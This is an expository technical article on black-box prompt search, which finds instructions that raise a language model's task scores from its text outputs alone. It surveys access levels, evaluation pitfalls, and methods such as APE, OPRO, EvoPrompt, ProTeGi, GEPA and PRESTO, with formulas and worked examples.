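# Black-box prompt search: finding prompts from a model's outputs alone

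## What is black-box prompt search, and what can it see?

Black-box prompt search methods use only a language model's text output to find natural-language instructions that change what the model does. The searcher sends the model an instruction (the prompt) along with questions, checks its answers against known correct ones, and uses the number of correct answers to decide which instruction to try next. Some people want to find a prompt that works better, while others want to learn what kinds of wording a model responds to.

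When asked to give the opposite of a word, GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, scores 0.70 with the human-written prompt "Write a word that means the opposite of the input word". *ACING* (Kharrat, Fourati and Canini, 2024) used a program to propose other instructions, scored each one, and kept the best. That was "Take a word and change it to its opposite", which scores 0.82, an improvement few readers would have guessed from the wording.

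In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran a search that starts with a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writing 24 prompts. Another model answers a batch of labelled questions with each prompt. The five prompts with the highest accuracy go back to the first model, which writes 24 variations on them. Three rounds of this bring the total to 96 prompts. The search then tests the best few on questions it has not used before and returns the one that does best.

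The *target model* is the model whose behaviour the searcher tries to change. Its weights stay frozen. The *generator* is the model or procedure that writes the prompts, and each prompt it proposes is a *candidate*. One model can be both target and generator, as Qwen3.5-27B was in one of the four sets of experiments that Batorski and colleagues ran. The *score* is the number, computed from the target model's outputs, that the searcher wants to raise. It is usually accuracy, but the same team also searched for prompts that made a model answer wrongly, pick option (A), or return even numbers.

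The *search budget* is the number of calls to the target model that a search may make. Papers count it in different units. Kharrat and colleagues allow 165 evaluations, but each evaluation runs one candidate on a whole set of questions, so with twenty questions the budget would be 3,300 calls. Two other settings affect every score. The *output cap* is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the target model may write in one response, and *answer extraction* is the rule a program uses to find the final answer in that response. A model gets no credit for correct reasoning if it hits the cap before finishing, or for a correct answer that the program fails to extract.

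### The formal problem

Let *x* be a question, *y* its correct answer, and *D* the distribution from which such pairs come. Given a prompt *p* and a question *x*, the target model *M* produces an answer *ŷ*, and a scoring function *s* assigns that answer a value between 0 and 1. The searcher wants the prompt with the highest expected score:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} A(p), \qquad A(p) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim M(\cdot\mid p,x)}\big[s(\hat{y},y)\big]$$

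The outer expectation averages over questions, and the inner one averages over the answers the model might give to the same question. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a loss to minimise. Kharrat and colleagues include only the outer one and treat the model as a function with one output per input, which is harmless as long as repeated calls return the same answer.

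Nobody can solve this exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, call the objective intractable for this reason. Nor does the searcher know *D*. What they have is a finite list of *n* labelled questions, and the average score on that list:

$$\hat{A}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

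A search therefore returns the candidate with the highest estimated score among those it tried. The generator may have missed a better prompt, and the selected prompt's estimated score may be higher than its true score.

A careful search keeps three separate sets of questions to avoid overstating how well its chosen prompt performs. The *training set* guides the search from round to round, the *validation set* is used to pick the winning prompt, and the *test set* is used once, at the end, to measure it. The winner's score on questions used to choose it is too high on average, because it won partly by luck on those questions. This excess is called *selection inflation*. Batorski and colleagues keep the three sets disjoint. They also split the training set into pieces, so that each round scores its candidates mostly on fresh questions, and mix in a small sample of earlier questions to discourage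 prompts that no longer work on them.

Papers don't name these sets consistently, so a reader has to check how each one is used. Kharrat and colleagues, for example, use their "validation" set both to guide the search and to pick the winning prompt, which they then evaluate on a separate test set.

### Three levels of access

How well a searcher can look for *p*\* depends on what the target model gives back. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators of AI companies' models, and the same levels fit here. White-box access is full access, including internal activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers some internals, such as input embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens inside the model) or log-probabilities (the logarithms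 of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens). Black-box access lets a searcher query the system and observe its outputs.

Gradients give a searcher a direction. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used them to decide which new token to put in a given place in a prompt. For each token *w* in the vocabulary, with embedding **w**, they estimated how much swapping it in would raise the log-probability of the correct label:

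$$\text{gain}(w) \approx \mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

The searcher computes the gradient with respect to the embedding of the token being replaced. With one forward and one backward pass through the model, the searcher can rank every token in the vocabulary by its estimated effect as a replacement. The searcher then runs the model on the top few and keeps the one that does best.

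Output probabilities let a searcher measure small improvements in a prompt but, unlike gradients, don't show which direction to change it in. Suppose one prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and another gives it 0.40, but a wrong answer remains more likely under both. Accuracy is zero for both prompts, but the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*(*y*), falls from 2.30 to 0.92, so the searcher can tell that the second prompt is closer. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) uses cross-entropy by default for this reason, describing accuracy as a sparse and less informative reward, especially when labelled data are few.

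With *output-only access*, the searcher can send text and read the text that comes back, but sees nothing else of the target model. They can still compute anything that depends on the text, such as whether the answer is right, how long it is, or how a second model rates it. They can also estimate rough probabilities by asking the same thing many times and counting the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), a study of how to identify the model behind an interface, includes an experiment that does this with up to 16 samples per passage. This was enough because the test needed only a rough ranking of probabilities. Sampling is a crude substitute for real log-probabilities. Sixteen samples give estimates in steps of one sixteenth, and a token with a true probability of 1% fails to appear about 85% of the time. Every candidate also needs sixteen times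 as many calls.

Companies that host models often offer only this last level. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (Diao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists commercial, ethical, legal and security reasons for keeping weights private. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities are also risky to release, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash return log-probabilities, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not, according to *DECK* (2026), a study of model errors. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some interfaces return them only for the few most likely tokens.

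Support also varies between models, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and added that GPT-5.1 still returned some. A search that needs probabilities can therefore stop working when the provider replaces a model, while a search that reads only text doesn't depend on this support.

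### From gradients to plain language

Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt, an early prompt-search method, to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned. Both models fill in a blank in a sentence. On movie-review sentiment, AutoPrompt's prompts brought RoBERTa to 91.4% accuracy on the test set, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The best prompt added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to the end of the review, which a person would be unlikely to write.

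Much of the work that followed replaced the prompt's words with a sequence of adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, and tuned it by gradient descent while the model stayed frozen. Soft prompts worked but did not correspond to any readable instruction, which *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives as one motive for the later return to language. They also required access to the model's internals.

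In 2022, two methods did without gradients, and both were called "black-box". Black-Box Tuning, by Sun and colleagues, still searches for a soft prompt of 50 vectors, which contain tens of thousands of numbers. That is too many for trial and error, so the method varies only 500 numbers and expands them into the full prompt with a fixed random matrix. An evolutionary algorithm proposes values for the 500 numbers and keeps those that lower the loss, using at most 8,000 calls to the model. Each call sends in embeddings and returns logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a successor, BBTv2, also inserts vectors at every intermediate layer.

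Diao and colleagues objected that commercial interfaces such as GPT-3's accept only text, so nobody could run Black-Box Tuning on them. Their own method, BDPL, sends ordinary tokens, which makes it closer to text-only search than Black-Box Tuning is. But it still needs more than text back, because it minimises cross-entropy or a hinge loss, and computing either one requires the interface to return a number for each possible label.

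Both methods are "black-box" as Diao and colleagues define it, which means having no access to parameters or gradients. That is a weaker condition than output-only access, and other labels are used even more loosely. *ExecTune* (2026) lists AutoPrompt among "gradient-free" techniques, although gradients guide its search. It is safer to check what goes into the target model and what comes out. By that test, the antonym search was output-only. Kharrat and colleagues feed vectors into the generator, an open model called Vicuna-13B, but GPT-4o only receives and returns text.

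Prompt search moved to plain language once language models could write prompts themselves. Automatic Prompt Engineer (2022) used a language model to propose instructions and help rank them, although one version of its score still used log-probabilities. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) required only some training data and access to a model's interface. Its "gradient" is a written criticism of the current prompt, which a language model uses to revise the prompt. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many evolutionary, bandit and tree-search methods developed since.

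### Two reasons to search

Pryzant and colleagues wanted better prompts, as did Kharrat and colleagues. For that purpose, a researcher can compare the found prompt with the one they would otherwise have used, on unseen questions, and keep whichever does better without needing to know why it works.

Shin and colleagues wanted to measure what a model knows. They reasoned that if some prompt gets a frozen model to classify reviews correctly, the model already had that ability, so prompting gives a lower bound on its knowledge. Batorski and colleagues study *prompt sensitivity*, which is how much a model's outputs or scores vary when the prompt changes and the questions do not. They look for *spurious prompts*, which are meant to have no visible connection to the task, and ask whether these still change the score. They say they are not competing with prompt-engineering methods.

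This second aim needs stronger controls because it involves a causal claim. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 92.0% under the spurious prompts that the search found. It scored 83.1% under both a standard instruction to reason step by step and prompts from PromptWizard, an optimiser that uses information about the task. These results are enough for someone who only wants the problems solved, but concluding that the model is sensitive to these particular irrelevant words requires ruling out other explanations.

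Almost any irrelevant prompt might have done as well. Testing this requires a *random baseline*, a set of prompts produced without feedback from scores but with the same budget and selection rule as the search. The usual form is *blind generation*, in which the generator writes candidates without seeing how earlier ones scored. The comparison prompts might also have been poor, so the test needs a good *task-aware baseline*, a prompt that someone wrote or optimised with open knowledge of the task. The found prompt may also hint at the task. Batorski and colleagues reject any mathematics prompt containing words such as "equation" or "calculate", but a list of forbidden words cannot catch every hint. Finally, the prompt may have made answers shorter or tidier, so that more of them fit under the output cap or could be extracted for scoring. The score would then rise without any improvement in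 the model's mathematics.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence too. It shows that one generator, within one budget, found nothing.

### Why one answer tells so little

A single answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give it. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at temperature zero the model always writes the most likely token. A searcher then sees the same text whether that token had a probability of 51% or 99%. A candidate prompt can therefore make the correct answer much more likely and still get no credit, because another answer remains more likely. Averaging over questions gives a finer score, but the number of questions limits its precision. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and similar puzzles, every score that Batorski and colleagues report for the standard comparison prompts is an even whole percentage, which is consistent with a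 test of fifty questions worth two percentage points each.

The answer is also noisy, and temperature zero removes less of the noise than one might expect. Write π(*x*) for the chance that the model answers question *x* correctly under a given prompt. If the searcher draws *n* questions at random and collects one answer to each, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_x[\pi(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))]\Big) = \frac{A(1-A)}{n}$$

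The first term comes from which questions happened to be sampled, and the second from randomness in the model's answers. If decoding is deterministic, π(*x*) is always 0 or 1 and the second term is zero, but the first is larger by the same amount, so the total for a given accuracy *A* does not change. Rerunning the prompt on the same questions then gives the same score, but that score is still just as uncertain an estimate of accuracy on new questions. At 70% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points. Two prompts with true accuracies of 70% and 74%, each tested on a separate set of 100 questions, would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in four.

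Full determinism is hard to get on hosted models. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that Anthropic has said temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. The same guide reports that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a developer sets the temperature to anything but its default. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that the interface ignores the setting for Claude 5 Sonnet, so a searcher who asks for temperature zero could easily believe, wrongly, that they had it. Cohere lets developers fix the random seed, which makes outputs repeat across consecutive requests, but cautions that model updates may invalidate the seed.

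## How does a search produce new prompts?

Output-only access doesn't show a searcher how to change a prompt, so the new wording has to come from somewhere else. Nearly every method gets it by running some version of the same loop:

```
kept    ← starting prompts
history ← their scores and the target model's answers
repeat until the search budget runs out:
    PROPOSE  candidates ← generator(task material, feedback from history)
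    FILTER   drop duplicates and candidates that break a rule
    SCORE    for each remaining candidate:
                 run the target model on a batch of labelled questions
                 add the answers and their average score to history
    KEEP     kept ← the most promising of the old and new prompts
return the kept prompt with the highest validation score
```

The number of model calls needed to test one round of candidates is the number of candidates times the questions per candidate times the answers per question. Generating the candidates adds calls, but usually far fewer, because writing a candidate takes one or two calls and testing it takes dozens or hundreds.

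The methods differ mostly in what feedback the generator receives. Some generators get no information about earlier results, some get a list of scores, and some get a written description of each mistake.

### Random edits to phrases

The simplest generator edits an existing instruction at random. Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *GrIPS*, start from an instruction written for people and use a parser to split it into phrases. Each round makes five copies and applies one random edit to each:

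- **Delete** removes a phrase and stores it.
- **Swap** exchanges two phrases.
- **Paraphrase** replaces a phrase with a rewording from a small paraphrasing model.
- **Add** puts a previously deleted phrase back at a random place.

The target model then answers 100 labelled questions with each copy. The score is balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, plus a bonus for using a mixture of labels:

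$$\text{score} = \text{BalancedAccuracy} + 10H, \qquad H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>* is the share of the 100 answers that gave label *y*, so the searcher can compute it from text alone. Suppose one copy reaches 62% and splits its answers evenly between two labels, while another reaches 63% but gives the same label 85% of the time. With natural logarithms, the first copy wins by 68.9 to 67.2. If the winning copy also scores higher than the current instruction, it replaces that instruction. Otherwise the next round tries five new edits of the existing instruction. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the score stops improving.

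One task asked for the less toxic of two passages, and its original instruction defined toxicity. The version found for InstructGPT curie, an early OpenAI model, omitted the definition and scored better. For classifying tweets as positive or negative, the final instruction was "in this task, you are given a text from tweets . In this task." It also improved accuracy, although it no longer mentions the two labels.

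The search uses scores only to decide whether to keep an edit, not to choose which phrase to edit next. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits cannot add significant new information. If the starting instruction leaves out a rule that the task depends on, the search cannot add it.

### Guessing the instruction from examples

A language model can write an instruction from scratch when given examples of what the instruction should achieve. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) built Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) on this idea in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. Its generator takes a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs, five in the main experiments, and proposes an instruction that could have produced those outputs. Cui and colleagues reproduce a typical template, which describes a friend who read an instruction and wrote an output for every input.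 The template then lists the pairs and ends with "The instruction was:". After the pairs tall/short, hot/cold and early/late, a model might continue with "write the opposite of each word".

Sampling many continuations gives a pool of candidate prompts. APE scores them on a small random subset of the training questions, drops the weak ones, scores the rest on fresh questions, and repeats until only a few remain. It then scores those on the whole training set and returns the best.

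Zhou and colleagues also tried asking a model for variations on the best candidates. This improved the pool as a whole, but the highest score tended not to change, so they left the step out of APE's default method. The default generator therefore receives no information about how candidates scored. All of the method's gain over a single guess comes from choosing among many guesses, which makes it very close to blind generation.

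APE can score instructions in either of two ways. Execution accuracy measures whether the target model's answer matches the correct one, and requires only the model's text output. The likelihood score is log *P*(*A* | *ρ*, *Q*), the log-probability of the correct answer *A* given instruction *ρ* and question *Q*. This score requires more than output-only access, because the searcher needs the probability of an answer the model may not have written.

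### Showing the generator earlier scores

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the generator the results of earlier attempts. Their method, OPRO, builds a meta-prompt containing the 20 best instructions found so far with their scores, and three training questions that show where a new instruction would go. It ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. OPRO sends the meta-prompt eight times at temperature 1.0, scores the eight instructions that come back, and updates the list.

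In one run on GSM8K, the target model was Google's PaLM 2-L and the starting instruction was "Let's solve the problem", which had a training accuracy of 60.5%. The second step produced "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together", at 63.2%. That instruction then joined the list the generator had to improve on. Step 4 produced "Let's break it down!" at 71.3%, and step 6 "Let's do the math!" at 78.2%. The run's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared about a hundred steps later, at step 107, and reached 80.2%, a gain of two points.

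Yang and colleagues scored each candidate on 3.5% of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, or about 260. Scoring eight candidates per step takes roughly 2,100 calls, so the default 200 steps take more than 400,000.

The run improved in jumps, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the list. After a much better instruction appears, the generator writes others like it, and these gradually replace the weaker ones. Eventually the list contains only good instructions, and all eight of the generator's proposals improve together. The same process can narrow a search, since a list full of near-copies leads the generator to write more of them. Placing the best instructions last in the list worked better than placing them first or shuffling them, perhaps because models tend to imitate what comes at the end of their input.

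### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and use the scores to choose parents. The generator takes the parents' text and writes a new prompt from it. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests two versions, both starting with a mix of human-written and model-written prompts.

The genetic version picks two parents at random, giving prompt *i* with score *s<sub>i</sub>* the probability

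$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}$$

In a population of three prompts with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the chances of being picked as a parent on each draw are 45%, 30% and 25%. If the draw selects "Classify the comment as positive or negative" and "Read the review and decide whether its author liked the film", the generator first crosses them, which might give "Read the comment and classify it as positive or negative". It then mutates the result, perhaps into "Read the comment and decide whether its tone is positive or negative". After *N* new prompts have been produced this way, the method scores them, merges them with the *N* older prompts and keeps the best *N*. When scores are close, such as 0.80 and 0.75, the better prompt is only slightly more likely to become a parent, so most of the selection happens when the method keeps the best *N*.

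The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for vectors that forms a new point **y** = **a** + *F*(**b** − **c**) from three existing ones. The generator finds the parts where two random prompts from the population differ and rewrites only those, on the assumption that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps. It combines the rewritten parts with the best current prompt, then crosses the result with a fourth prompt. The method keeps either the fourth prompt or its descendant, whichever scores higher.

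The instructions for crossing and mutating are themselves prompts, and in EvoPrompt they never change. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let them evolve as well. Each member of their population holds two task prompts, which the target model applies one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt." A round draws two members, compares their accuracy on random batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Writing *P* for a task prompt, *M* for a mutation prompt and *H* for a fixed instruction on how to change mutation prompts, the basic moves are

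$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

where + joins two texts. A mutation prompt that produces good task prompts survives along with them.

Promptbreeder picks one of nine operators at random for each mutation. One operator doesn't use the parent prompts. It gives the generator the task description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as a new prompt. This adds variety after the prompts in the population have started to become similar. Repeated mutation can also produce prompts that are very unlike ordinary instructions. The best prompt Fernando and colleagues report for GSM8K without worked examples is essentially the word "SOLUTION".

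### Written criticism of mistakes

A score of 70% gives the generator no information about what went wrong in the other 30%. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) prints OPRO's meta-prompt beside one from PE2, another optimiser. PE2 gives a model the questions that were answered incorrectly with the current prompt, along with the correct answers, and has it explain why the prompt could have led to those mistakes.

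Such explanations are the "gradients" in ProTeGi, the method of Pryzant and colleagues. Suppose the prompt is "Decide whether this comment is sarcastic". One step goes as follows:

1. The target model answers a batch of 64 training questions, and the method collects the errors.
2. A model reads four of the errors and writes four criticisms of the prompt. One might be that the prompt doesn't explain how to treat exaggerated praise.
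3. A model rewrites the prompt once for each criticism, giving four new prompts.
4. A model paraphrases each new prompt twice, which brings the total to twelve for this group of errors.
5. The method picks eight of the parent's new prompts at random, scores them together with those of the other parents, and carries the best four into the next step.

With four parents, finding the errors takes 256 calls. Scoring 32 candidates takes another 384 to 1,600, because Pryzant and colleagues tried budgets averaging 12 to 50 evaluations per candidate and gave more to the promising ones. Keeping four prompts worked slightly better than keeping one. On a fake-news task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67 with four and 0.63 with one.

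TextGrad, introduced in 2024, extends written criticism to systems made of several model calls. It starts from a criticism of the final output and works backwards, commenting on each earlier part, including the prompts. It then uses these comments to revise the prompts.

Criticism based only on errors can also damage a prompt, because a rewrite that fixes a few mistakes may delete a sentence responsible for many correct answers. Davari and colleagues saw this when they moved prompts tuned for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. On a set of questions about a table of penguins, the transferred prompt scored 95.8% before further search and 92.3% after 15 rounds of revision with PromptAgent, an optimiser that learns from errors. Their method, TRAS, also asks a model which parts of the prompt explain the correct answers, and tells the generator to preserve them. It samples several comments of each kind and merges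 them, so that one odd comment has less influence. Starting from the same transferred prompt, TRAS reached 98.0%.

#### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written criticism with an evolutionary search. It can handle systems with several prompts, revising one at a time. In each round, it picks a candidate, runs it on a small batch of training questions and records the full text of each run, including reasoning and tool calls. A scoring program returns a number and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message. A model then uses the records and feedback to rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

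The resulting prompts can contain much more than the starting ones. One system answers questions by searching for documents twice, and the prompt for its second search began as a single line naming the inputs and the output. The final version adds an explanation that the first search usually covers only one side of the question, an instruction not to repeat the question, and the example query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". Random phrase edits could not have produced these additions. The prompt search may have copied the example from a training question, so such a prompt needs to be tested on questions the generator has never seen.

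GEPA also has an unusual way of choosing which candidate to revise. Imagine three candidates and four validation questions, with 1 for a correct answer:

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA uses Pareto selection, which keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on every question. It first lists the best candidates for each question, which are A and C for the first two, A for the third and B for the fourth. It then removes C, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A leads on three questions and B on one, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B has a poor average, but it may contain the rule needed for question 4. A search that always revises the best candidate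 would pick A every time, and one that keeps the top two would keep A and C, so neither would revise B.

Agrawal and colleagues changed only this rule and compared the results on four tasks using Qwen3 8B. Pareto selection improved the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always revising the best candidate gained 6.1 points, and keeping the top four gained 5.1. On one of the tasks, IFBench, always revising the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4. The evidence is limited to four tasks and one small model, but the gap is large.

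Full GEPA runs on that model took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts. A rollout is one complete execution of the system and may involve several model calls. GEPA used most of the rollouts for validation, and it uses validation results to choose between candidate prompts but doesn't show them to the generator.

### Predicting which prompt will score well

The methods described so far can evaluate a candidate prompt only by testing it. A surrogate model predicts candidates' scores from earlier results, so the search can use its calls on the candidates that look best. MIPRO (2024; later version MIPROv2) uses a surrogate model to choose combinations of an instruction and worked examples.

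It first prepares the ingredients. As Cui and colleagues describe it, MIPRO runs a default instruction and saves successful input-output pairs as possible examples. A language model writes possible instructions with the help of extra material, such as patterns it has noticed in the data. The search then looks for the best combination, using a surrogate called a tree-structured Parzen estimator. This splits past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how often each option *x* appears in the two groups, and prefers options with a high ratio

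$$\frac{\ell(x)}{g(x)} = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among good trials}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among the rest}}$$

Suppose a search has tried 20 combinations and counts the top five as good. Instruction 3 appears in three of those five and in three of the other fifteen, so its ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Instruction 1 appears in one of the good combinations and six of the others, so its ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The next trial will probably use instruction 3 and a set of examples chosen the same way. Real implementations smooth these counts so that an untried option can still be chosen.

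The surrogate affects only which combination the search tries next, so if none of the instructions written at the start is good, more trials won't produce a better one. MIPROv2 can make up for weak instructions with its examples, but these make its prompts longer. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

### Searching through a helper model

Surrogates and gradient estimates work most naturally with numbers, so some methods add a second model that the searcher can feed vectors into directly. This is possible because the helper is an open model running on the searcher's own machine, like Vicuna-13B in the antonym search.

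Kharrat and colleagues set out the chain in their work on ACING. The search chooses a short vector **a** with entries between 0 and 1. As in Black-Box Tuning, a fixed random matrix *P* expands it into a soft prompt **z** = *P***a**. The helper *h* reads **z** together with some worked examples *E* of the task and writes an instruction, which the target model *M* then uses. The search tries to solve

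$$\max_{\mathbf{a}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[s\big(M(h(P\mathbf{a},E),\,x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The helper stays frozen too. The methods in this group differ in how they pick the next vector.

**InstructZero** uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a probabilistic model to the vectors and scores collected so far, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every other vector. It then tries a vector whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough to be worth checking. INSTINCT, a similar method, replaces the probabilistic model with a neural network that predicts the score from the helper's internal activations.

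**ZOPO** uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from function values alone. The simplest way is to move a small distance *δ* in a direction **u** and see how much the score changes:

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{u} \approx \frac{f(\mathbf{z}+\delta\mathbf{u}) - f(\mathbf{z})}{\delta}$$

Doing this for many directions would take many calls. ZOPO instead fits a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to the scores it already has and uses the model's slope to decide where to move next.

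**ACING** trains two kinds of small neural network by reinforcement learning. The actor outputs a probability distribution π over vectors, and the critic *Q* predicts the score of a given vector. In one step, the actor samples **a**, the helper writes an instruction, and the target model answers the scoring questions, which gives an average score *r*. The critic then adjusts to reduce the error ½(*Q*(**a**) − *r*)², and the actor adjusts to minimise

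$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(\mathbf{a}) - Q(\mathbf{a})\big]$$

The first term penalises the actor for concentrating on a few vectors too early, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term favours vectors with a high predicted score. ACING trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because a single critic tends to overestimate scores.

#### Why different vectors give the same instruction

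The vectors vary continuously, but the helper writes discrete tokens, choosing the one with the highest logit at each position. A small change in **z** shifts all the logits slightly, but the token changes only if another token's logit becomes the highest. If the leading token is ahead by a margin *m* at some position, it stays the same under any change that moves every logit by less than *m*/2. A region of vectors therefore leads to the same instruction. The worked examples probably add to the effect, since they push the helper towards the same obvious description of the task whatever the vector.

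In *PRESTO*, Chu, Lee and Kim (2025) measured how often different soft prompts produce the same instruction. They fed 10,000 different soft prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and got about 6,500 distinct instructions. The most frequent instruction came from more than 1,000 soft prompts, while the hundredth most frequent came from about five. A search that ignores these duplicates can score the same instruction repeatedly. ZOPO avoids this by keeping one vector per instruction and discarding the rest.

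PRESTO keeps the duplicates and uses them to train its surrogate, which works like INSTINCT's. Before the search starts, it generates the instruction for every vector in a large fixed sample and groups the vectors that gave the same text. It then does three things with the groups:

- When the target model has scored an instruction, every vector in the group receives that score.
- The 40 starting instructions come from groups that are large and that together resemble the full sample, so the first scores cover as much of the space as possible.
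- For instructions without a score, the surrogate pays a penalty when it predicts different scores for two vectors in the same group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}'}\big|m(\mathbf{z}) - m(\mathbf{z}')\big|^2$$

Here *m* is the surrogate's prediction, *v* an unscored instruction, and **z** and **z**′ two vectors that produce it.

Testing 165 instructions gave PRESTO more than 2,300 scored vectors, about 14 times as many as the other methods had. The surrogate learns more from the extra scores about how the helper turns vectors into text, but they add no information about the target model, which was still tested with at most 165 instructions. On 20 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the target model, sharing scores raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 59.6%, and all three changes together raised it to 62.9%.

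PRESTO's helper writes every instruction before the target model has scored any of them. The scores only guide which instructions to test. In a list of 6,500 instructions, 165 tests cover about 2.5%. ACING can keep producing new vectors, and therefore new instructions, throughout the search.

Scores can also train the generator. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write 16 prompts per step. They score each prompt and update the model's weights so that prompts scoring above the average become more likely. With 64 training questions, each answered once per prompt, a step takes 1,024 calls to the target model. This worked on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, but not on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. In their tests, GEPA also worked on IFBench but not on AIME, so the difference is probably not due to how either method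 writes its prompts.

### The methods compared

Apart from GEPA, PRESTO and p1, the methods in the table date from 2022 to 2024 and are best seen as the origins of current practice. Several remained standard baselines for years. Chu and colleagues compared PRESTO with APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, InstructZero, INSTINCT and ZOPO in 2025, and Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and TextGrad. In 2026, Gao and colleagues used GEPA as a baseline, and Batorski and colleagues used PromptWizard.

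The access column describes the default version of each method. A round is one pass through the loop, and the counts include only calls to the target model.

| Method | Access needed | Feedback used | What it can change | Calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrIPS (origin, 2022) | Output-only; a cross-entropy variant needs probabilities | Whether an edit raised the score | Phrases already in the instruction | 5 candidates × 100 questions = 500 |
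| APE (origin, 2022) | Output-only; the likelihood score needs log-probabilities | None reaches the generator; scores filter the pool | Whole instruction | Pool size × batch size, falling as candidates drop out |
| OPRO (origin, 2023) | Output-only; some runs place the instruction at the start of the model's answer | The 20 best prompts with their scores | Whole instruction | 8 × about 260 questions ≈ 2,100 on GSM8K |
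| EvoPrompt (origin, 2023) | Output-only | Parents chosen or retained by score | Whole instruction, by recombining parents | Population size × scoring questions |
| Promptbreeder (origin, 2023) | Output-only | Winner of each pairwise contest | Task prompts and the prompts that mutate them | 200 for each member scored (100 questions, two prompts in turn) |
| ProTeGi (origin, 2023) | Output-only | Written criticism of errors | Whole instruction | About 640 to 1,860 with four parents |
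| TextGrad (origin, 2024) | Output-only | Written criticism passed back through the system | Any text in the system, including prompts | A batch for the current prompt, plus any check of the revision |
| MIPROv2 (origin, 2024) | Output-only | Surrogate fitted to past scores | Choice of instruction and worked examples | 1 combination × batch size |
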